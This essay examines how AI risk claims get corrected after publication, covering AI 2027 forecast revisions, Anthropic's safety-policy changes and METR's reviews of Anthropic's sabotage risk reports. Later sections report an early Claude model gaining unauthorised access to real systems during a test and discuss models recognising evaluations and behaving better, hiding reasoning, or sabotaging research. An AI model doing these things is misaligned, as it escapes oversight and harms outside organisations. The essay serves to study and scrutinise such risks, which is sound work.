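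The personal medians come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Lifland says he moved his median to 2033 partly because of corrections to the model.

The AI 2027 authors had challenged critics to build something better, and a researcher at METR tried. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 adjustable numbers, where the AI Futures Model has 33. According to the note, changing just one of the 33, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. titotal had made the same objection to the earlier model that the AI Futures Model replaced.

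By August 2026 the authors largely agreed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they described "huge weaknesses" in relying on task length, because it was unclear what length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

Kokotajlo's estimates show how the simple version works. He thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put full automation in spring 2028. A third forecaster in the group gave a 60% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Overall, the group's dates had moved slightly earlier since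 the spring.

Kokotajlo felt more confident because estimates based on task length, uplift and company revenue gave about the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three and run them through the same model, and the authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The uplift estimate also relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overrate how much AI helps them.

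### The early predictions against events

AI 2027 did well on the first of the five conditions for useful early disclosure, that the claim is specific enough to be wrong. It gave numbers and dates for dozens of predictions, and its authors have graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had forecast. Most of the unquantified predictions for 2025 were on track, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

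AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, while the story gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

How progress on task length compares with the forecast depends on which curve is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the AI 2027 scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. Someone who had saved the graph in April would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, even though running the code would have suggested it was on time.

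In August the authors raised their estimate of real-world progress to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. They had also dropped some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions they counted. The story's predictions for mid-2026 had been less accurate than its earlier ones. For example, China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, as far as the authors could tell. Their biggest numerical miss was on how much the public cares about AI, where the survey they had chosen showed no change. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. That may be true, but forecasters are more likely to think so after a miss.

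Some predictions were too vague to grade. A reader of the February grading pointed out that companies in the story update their models "frequently", with no indication of how often. The authors also admitted in August that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. They now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecast clearer, but harder to refute if any government intervenes.

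The AI 2027 scenario places the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can yet check its main prediction. If progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would come in mid-2027.

### What could not be corrected in time

The fourth condition is that correction comes before the harm. Critics found the bad graph and the backwards argument within about ten weeks, and the authors had disclosed the bug by the end of the year. Finding these errors required only the code and some patience. Examining the code can't show whether doublings really get shorter, or what task length would let a company replace its programmers, because those questions are about systems that nobody has built.

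More data may not settle them early enough either. In February 2026 the authors guessed that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be highly confident about whether AI would begin its rapid self-improvement in 2027. Kokotajlo also feared that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. It might then be impossible to tell steady growth from the start of a jump to infinity. If the authors are right, the evidence may not arrive before the danger does, as Karnofsky suspected.

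A false alarm also does harm, and does it sooner. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model and had seen some do it. Anyone who made such a decision in the spring of 2025 did so before most of the corrections were made.

### Whether the story outran its corrections

Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and a video about the story drew millions of views. The corrections appeared in blog comments, an appendix and a technical post. When newspapers covered the new model in January 2026, several got it wrong. The authors complained that the *Guardian* and others had compared 2027, previously the most likely year, with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years. The authors conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

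The AI 2027 team could also have warned readers earlier. In June 2025 Lifland considered adding a notice that the timing forecast depended on intuitive choices, but he hesitated because too many people might then conclude that the forecast was useless. He wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The notice went up in December.

The best reply to this complaint is that a vague story could not have been corrected. If AI 2027 had said only that AI might transform the world fairly soon, critics would have had no 10% figure to attack or bug to find. The publicity also brought in the critic titotal, who had been happy to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, and examined the code only because the story kept spreading.

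This justifies publishing the numbers, and to some extent the drama, but not the way the authors presented their uncertainty. They could have published the same story and code with their median dates printed next to the title.

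## AI companies' safety frameworks as public drafts

Unlike the AI 2027 forecasters, who could change a date without breaking their word, a company that revises its safety framework may be breaking a promise, because the framework sets out what the company will do as well as what it fears. Karnofsky told critics to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists open questions and eventually resolves them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a long enough history to test that advice, and Karnofsky himself led its biggest revision.

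### Nine versions in under three years

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's web page of updates give this history:

| Version | Date | Main changes | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities | – |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of three; replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from a threshold | Frequent testing was rushed, and fixed tests go out of date |
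| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model | Few employees could do it, so it hardly affects the risk |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds risk reports and a roadmap of goals | One company cannot keep the overall risk low alone |
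| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold, and that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Readers pointed out unclear wording |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None given |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To fit the threat model better |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; shows complete risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Problems raised in discussion; some information is too sensitive for a growing staff |

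Anthropic does very well at revising its safety framework often, with five versions in 2026 alone. But the frequency of revisions does not show whether they improved the rules or relaxed them. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. For example, one round of tests had finished three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. This disclosure was useful because outsiders could hardly have discovered the lapses themselves. But Anthropic responded to three of the four partly by changing or clarifying the policy. It doubled the interval between tests, which may well produce better tests and also makes the deadline easier to meet.

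The promise that Anthropic dropped in version 2.1 had mattered to the policy's defenders. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the company had committed to work out, by the time it reached level 3, what would halt development after that level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in March 2025 and released its first level 3 model in May. The policy's change log records the decision, but the summary on Anthropic's web page omits it. The exemption for sophisticated insiders also came in May, just before the level 3 security standard first applied. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is sensible, though the timing gave critics grounds for suspicion. The biological threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which a trick for getting past the safeguards would allow more easily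 than a theft would.

### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a "public commitment" not to build or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

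The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures match theirs.

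In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz points out that these promises leave out the most likely situation, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. He also objects that Anthropic will decide whether its own argument is strong. An outsider can much more easily show that a company broke a specific promise, such as having a given protection in place before its models reach a given capability, than that it broke a promise to argue well.

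The pause was always conditional. GovAI notes that version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it previously began with strict requirements and relaxed them if rivals did not follow.

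### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky says that some of the old commitments distorted Anthropic's safety work. He thought the company could not build the safeguards required at the higher thresholds in time without pausing, possibly for years. He felt that staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards more adequate than they were, although he does not think they made unreasonable decisions.

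He also thinks the company set its targets in the wrong way. It asked what would make the risk low, and some of the answers were impossible to achieve. But the demand for strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) was difficult but achievable. Meeting it required many teams to cooperate, and he doubts they would have managed it without the policy. He therefore prefers ambitious goals that the company has a real chance of reaching.

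His argument against pausing alone depends partly on the evidence dilemma. He expects a long period in which nobody can show that the risk is low or persuade most people that it is high. A company that paused during that period would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, and some rivals would take advantage of the pause. This is a forecast of how governments and competitors would react, and no leading company has tested it with a long, costly pause.

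An episode just before the rewrite lends some support to his account of the pressure. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, along with a promise to produce an affirmative case that Anthropic had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels.

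Anthropic may have removed the rule because it made honest assessment harder, because the company was about to trigger it, or both. Anthropic partly made up for the loss by publishing a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, although it had concluded that the policy did not require one.

### The charge of broken promises

Mowshowitz objects that people made important decisions because they trusted Anthropic's promise to pause. He does not say that Anthropic should pause merely because it once promised to, and he thinks practically nobody holds that view. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks these assurances made it socially acceptable for them to work there and got critics to leave them alone.

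Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He thinks the company was right to abandon its promises, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking them. Mowshowitz agrees, and thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance instead of waiting until a promise became inconvenient. He still expects the change to make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments.

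Karnofsky's main reply is that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving a stronger impression. Habryka exempts him from the charge because he had described the commitments in weaker terms all along. This is a good defence of Karnofsky, but it does little to defend the colleagues who had used the word "commitment" to answer critics.

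The dispute shows a problem with Karnofsky's original proposal, which treated an if-then commitment as a rough draft. Correcting a threat model doesn't harm its critics, but revising a promise harms anyone who took a job, dropped a campaign or supported a weaker law because of it, even if the new version is better. A company can ask people to treat its framework as provisional, but then it should not expect them to trust it like a binding pledge.

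It would help if companies labelled which of their promises are firm. Mowshowitz says he would stop putting "commitment" in inverted commas if Anthropic identified which promises it could not change later, or could change only through a slower and clearer procedure. A framework could then contain a few firm promises and many provisional ones.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

GovAI's researchers initially reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied the details. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the loss of its promise to do so troubled them less than it troubled others. They welcomed the roadmap and the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to proceed. At the time, no other leading AI company did this in a structured way.

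GovAI's central argument is a comparison of three choices. Anthropic could have paused as promised and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and explained why. GovAI prefers the third choice, but its comparison omits a middle course that the same article recommends. Anthropic could have replaced the pause with smaller unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability.

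GovAI worries that other companies will cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any transparency. It also complains that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which it had previously kept under assessment without making them a formal category. It may have had good reasons for all three removals, but it gave none, so critics cannot check them.

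### Revisions that followed criticism

Anthropic has acknowledged outside criticism in at least one revision. It says readers of version 3.0 noticed two unclear passages, which it corrected in version 3.1. One was a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could have meant doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress.

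The other correction clarified that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. GovAI had said it was unclear what the company would do if it could not meet its own minimum commitments. Anthropic does not name the readers it heard from, so whether GovAI influenced the correction is only a guess. Mowshowitz's first post appeared the day before version 3.1 took effect, probably too late to affect it.

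Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request an outside review of a risk report. The change partly addresses an earlier complaint from both GovAI and Mowshowitz that the policy required such reviews too rarely.

In April Mowshowitz called Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons extremely high, because it required the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic redefined the threshold in May to refer to consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. It also changed other parts of the definition, and says only that the new version fits the threat model better. Mowshowitz may have influenced the revision, or Anthropic's own specialists may have noticed the same problem.

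Anthropic could easily settle such questions in its change log. When Lifland revised the AI 2027 model, he named the person who had suggested or inspired the changes. If Anthropic did the same, outsiders could see which kinds of criticism lead to changes. So far, the changes that match outside complaints concern definitions and review procedures, and Anthropic has not restored its promise to pause.

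### Whether the open questions get resolved

Anthropic's roadmap comes closest to the list of open questions that Karnofsky wanted. It sets safety goals with target dates, and the company promises to report whether it meets them. By 2 April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by completing an internal report on data retention and launching several ambitious security projects. Launching projects is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

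A third, more demanding goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran between April and September, and completed the goal in October, nearly three months early. This is a real test with a sensible comparison, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

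The hardest open question has been how to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic added an AI research threshold in version 2.0, split it in two in 2.1, replaced both with one in 3.0, clarified that in 3.1 and narrowed it in 3.4. The policy admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to meet it is for progress to double, and Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means:

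- Suppose that in an ordinary year, computing power triples and AI methods become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power.
- Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. Version 3.4 clarified that the overall pace of progress must rise, so it is not enough for progress to be faster than it would have been without AI. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of research and AI assistance brings it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace but the threshold has not been crossed.

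Anthropic said it had met the threshold four months after narrowing it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author but quotes the documents directly, found the statement in a filing of 10 November for the company's planned sale of shares. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the technical report for its newest model that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

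The declaration fits Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more honest when honesty does it less harm. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for threats, but does not automatically require a pause. But companies can be liable for misleading investors, which gives them a separate reason to be candid in a share prospectus. Outsiders cannot properly evaluate the decision, because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it.

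### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a full revision in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Anthropic revised its framework more often than either company and had produced four versions by the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion, one of Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating it as a tracked category and said it would address the risk through its other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. At least one company has probably misjudged how serious the threat is or whether a safety framework should cover it. Counting revisions would credit both companies without showing that they disagree.

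GovAI's fear about copying also needs some qualification, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their promises conditional on rivals' behaviour when Anthropic rewrote its policy. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's revision could still encourage further weakening.

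### Scoring the frameworks

Readers need a way to judge what a framework contains, as well as how often it changes. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, named capabilities that would make it pause development, or included a systematic search for unknown risks.

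Karnofsky would probably object to the standard, since he thinks AI companies cannot yet manage risk as rigorously as a nuclear regulator. His objection is strongest for the missing 48%, which no company had achieved. It is much weaker for the gap between 35% and 52%, which a company could close without any new science by adopting practices that at least one competitor already used.

A score based on documents also can't show whether a company follows its framework or ignores it. Someone using these criteria would probably mark Anthropic down for removing its promise to pause, whereas GovAI thinks admitting the promise was unrealistic is better than keeping one the company would not honour. The scores are useful for finding what a framework lacks, but they do not measure how safe a company is.

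### Who publishes, and what the law requires

All twelve of those companies had published something to criticise, and none of them was Chinese. SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, counted 857 Chinese model releases and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%. Developers may have tested the other models and kept the results private, but outsiders cannot correct results they have never seen. Public criticism therefore falls mainly on the companies that disclose the most. Mowshowitz and GovAI could compare Anthropic's promises line by line because Anthropic had published all of them.

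Laws can reduce this imbalance by making disclosure compulsory. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also summarise publicly how they assessed its catastrophic risks. They send some information only to the state, including reports of serious safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

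The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code is therefore closer to the restricted disclosure that Kolt and colleagues proposed than to open critique. GovAI thinks the information in Anthropic's risk reports is broadly consistent with what California and the EU code expect companies to provide, so Anthropic publishes some material that other companies could choose to share only with officials.

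SB 53 turns part of Karnofsky's advice into law by requiring companies to explain their revisions. It may also encourage vague frameworks, because a developer risks a fine of up to $1 million if it breaks a precise promise in its framework but has little to fear if it promises only to aim for something. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had called its roadmap items "goals" for this reason. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so it can revise parts of the Responsible Scaling Policy that the law may not cover.

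### Who has to answer the critics

The third condition for early disclosure to improve a risk claim is that someone answers the critics. Under Anthropic's policy, several people have a right to raise objections, but hardly anyone is entitled to a reply. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They receive staff comments, which the company "may also use" to improve the report. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

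Outside reviewers of the risk reports can publish their disagreements, as long as they do not reveal confidential information. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions but does not promise to respond to their conclusions. Anyone else can publish criticism, but with no assurance that Anthropic will consider it.

Anthropic often replies to prominent critics. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the company's record in October 2026 partly by saying that it had held back its Mythos model for four months. Later that month, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed Amodei's reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin during an argument about a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

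GovAI argued in its review of version 3.0 that if no company can keep the risk low alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. His proposal is much closer to what GovAI wanted, although he does not present it as a response to GovAI.

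He also announced a small voluntary step. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Even if the dangerous period lasted six generations of models, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to only twelve weeks. But Häggström could criticise this promise with simple arithmetic because it is far more precise than a promise to make a strong argument.

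Mowshowitz, unlike most critics, has said what would change his mind. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. Holding back Mythos delayed a release without necessarily stopping development, and 14 days is hardly an extended period. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed training. That comes closer to Mowshowitz's condition, but whether it is enough depends on how long the delay lasted and what it cost.

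## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside reviews

A risk report is a company's published argument, with evidence, about how much risk its current models pose. Anthropic's policy now requires these reports, but the company published its first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 as practice, before it had to. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues released it while they still disagreed with their reviewers on some points, because they thought the subject too urgent to wait for a consensus. Karnofsky, one of the four main authors, had recommended much the same approach for safety frameworks.

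Anthropic withholds some of the evidence in a risk report from the public because publishing it would help rival companies or people planning to misuse a model. It therefore asked METR, the nonprofit whose task-length measurements the AI 2027 forecasters used, to read the unredacted report and publish a review, which everyone else has to rely on for the evidence they can't see.

### What the pilot report argued

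The pilot report concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions that the model might take on its own initiative and that would contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model undermining safety research or corrupting the data used to train its successors. Three general claims counted against all nine:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
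2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The claims support each other because a model poses little or no threat of this kind unless it has dangerous goals and is reliable enough to act on them. Bowman and colleagues did not think the three claims were enough alone, so they also assessed each of the nine routes. They concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

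### How METR checked it

METR's review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent it a draft of the risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff also saw an internal review by another Anthropic team and sample data from the company's tests of the model's behaviour. They then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that the report's argument seemed to depend on.

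One of these concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers can look for signs of bad intentions in this text, but it is weaker evidence if training has rewarded the model for reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

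This is the clearest case of a METR review correcting a factual error. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found it by reading the public report, and Anthropic seems not to have known about it until METR asked.

METR had to take other answers on trust. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to compare their accounts, but had done only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

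METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical one is severe enough to threaten the main conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised the report in response, and the published review had 3 significant objections and 9 minor ones, some of them new. None was critical. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might have harmful tendencies that did not show in its written reasoning. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, and agreed that the risk was very low.

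Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered four things:

- how much the company had removed, and of what kind
- whether its stated reasons were good ones
- whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's
- whether anything missing mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR thought they were justified. The only redacted details that mattered to METR's verdict were about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of what it had shown the reviewers.

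Five days earlier, METR had described a narrower review it did for OpenAI. It reviewed the method of the experiments that OpenAI ran under its Preparedness Framework on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. METR's summary gives its recommendations alongside OpenAI's follow-up, which suits open critique well because readers can compare what METR asked for with what OpenAI did. The Anthropic review gives only the number of objections before and after, so readers cannot tell which of the missing objections Anthropic resolved and which METR dropped.

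### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4's goals came largely from an alignment assessment, which puts a model into invented situations to see whether it misbehaves. The results may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), because it may then behave better than it would otherwise. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this problem out.

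In its sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. By March 2026, METR's primary disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the report's alignment assessment. METR pointed out that the assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, so it could have missed other cases too. METR also found several of the report's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

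Evaluation awareness is a particular problem because it can undermine several pieces of evidence at once. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency, and a company runs three kinds of test, each with a one in ten chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises all three as tests and behaves well throughout, the chance of missing the tendency rises to just over 5%, about fifty times higher. A fourth test of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

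Evidence from real use partly avoids this problem, and METR relied on it. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But that evidence was available only after the release, and it depends on somebody noticing incidents.

In August 2026, Anthropic staff were assembling records of cybersecurity tests to share with METR when they found a batch that an earlier search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the batch contained a case from January in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents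 in July, but not this one.

The January incident happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it shows that a lack of known incidents is little reassurance when nobody has searched the records thoroughly. METR had recommended in October 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents. After the discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

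### The May 2026 review

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published on 8 May, METR gave its harshest verdict so far, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no".

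An invented example shows how much each problem matters. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether its model could replace a junior colleague. Nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank. If the 20 are a random sample of a large staff, the results allow these conclusions:

| Treatment of the blank answer | "Yes" answers | Share of all staff who would say yes could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
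| Counted as "no" | 0 of 20 | 14% |
| Left out | 0 of 19 | 15% |
| The person would have said "yes" | 1 of 20 | 22% |

(The last column is a 95% upper limit.) Counting the blank as a "no" rather than leaving it out barely changes the result. The small sample is a bigger problem, because even if all 20 people answered "no", one in seven of their colleagues could still disagree. Still, a person who skips the question may be unsure, and even one expert's uncertainty is worth knowing about when the question is whether a model has become dangerous.

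A coarse question can also mislead, however many people answer it. If the model let every researcher do twice as much work without replacing anyone, all 20 could truthfully say no. METR made a related objection to the argument as a whole. It said Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this could contribute to the same danger.

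METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and more finely graded answers. It also wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of those fields.

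METR's own tests are the stronger of these two reasons. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, because a company that had automated much of its research might well keep quiet about it. Anthropic also had to judge Opus 4.6 in February, before either reason was available, using evidence that METR found inadequate.

METR was still right to separate the conclusion from the argument. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, as Ord and colleagues acknowledged about collider safety reports, and a single overall verdict would have hidden either METR's agreement or its criticism. A headline such as "METR agrees risk is very low" would be accurate but would omit most of what the review found.

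METR published two versions of its March and May reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one of Anthropic's revised draft. It advises readers to use the first. This makes sense because the original draft shows how well Anthropic reasons without help. If METR had reviewed only the revised draft, the miscounted answer could have disappeared from the record, and readers would have thought Anthropic more careful than it was. The updated version of the May review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

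### The August 2026 report

On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models up to 15 July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the misalignment argument into eight claims and roughly rates the strength of many of them. It calls severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown to Anthropic "very unlikely", but says harm from it is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A critic can therefore attack one claim and see how much of the argument depends on it. The report's limitations section says that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, a problem METR had been raising for ten months.

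Most news coverage led with the changed rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that another disclosure in the report was more serious. For the first eleven months after Anthropic introduced its biological weapons filters with Claude Opus 4, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors.

Outsiders had debated whether Anthropic's protections were strong enough without knowing about a gap in them. Critics could discuss the gap only because Anthropic admitted it. METR would not have caught it in either of its reviews of the August report, since they cover the sections on misalignment and automated R&D.

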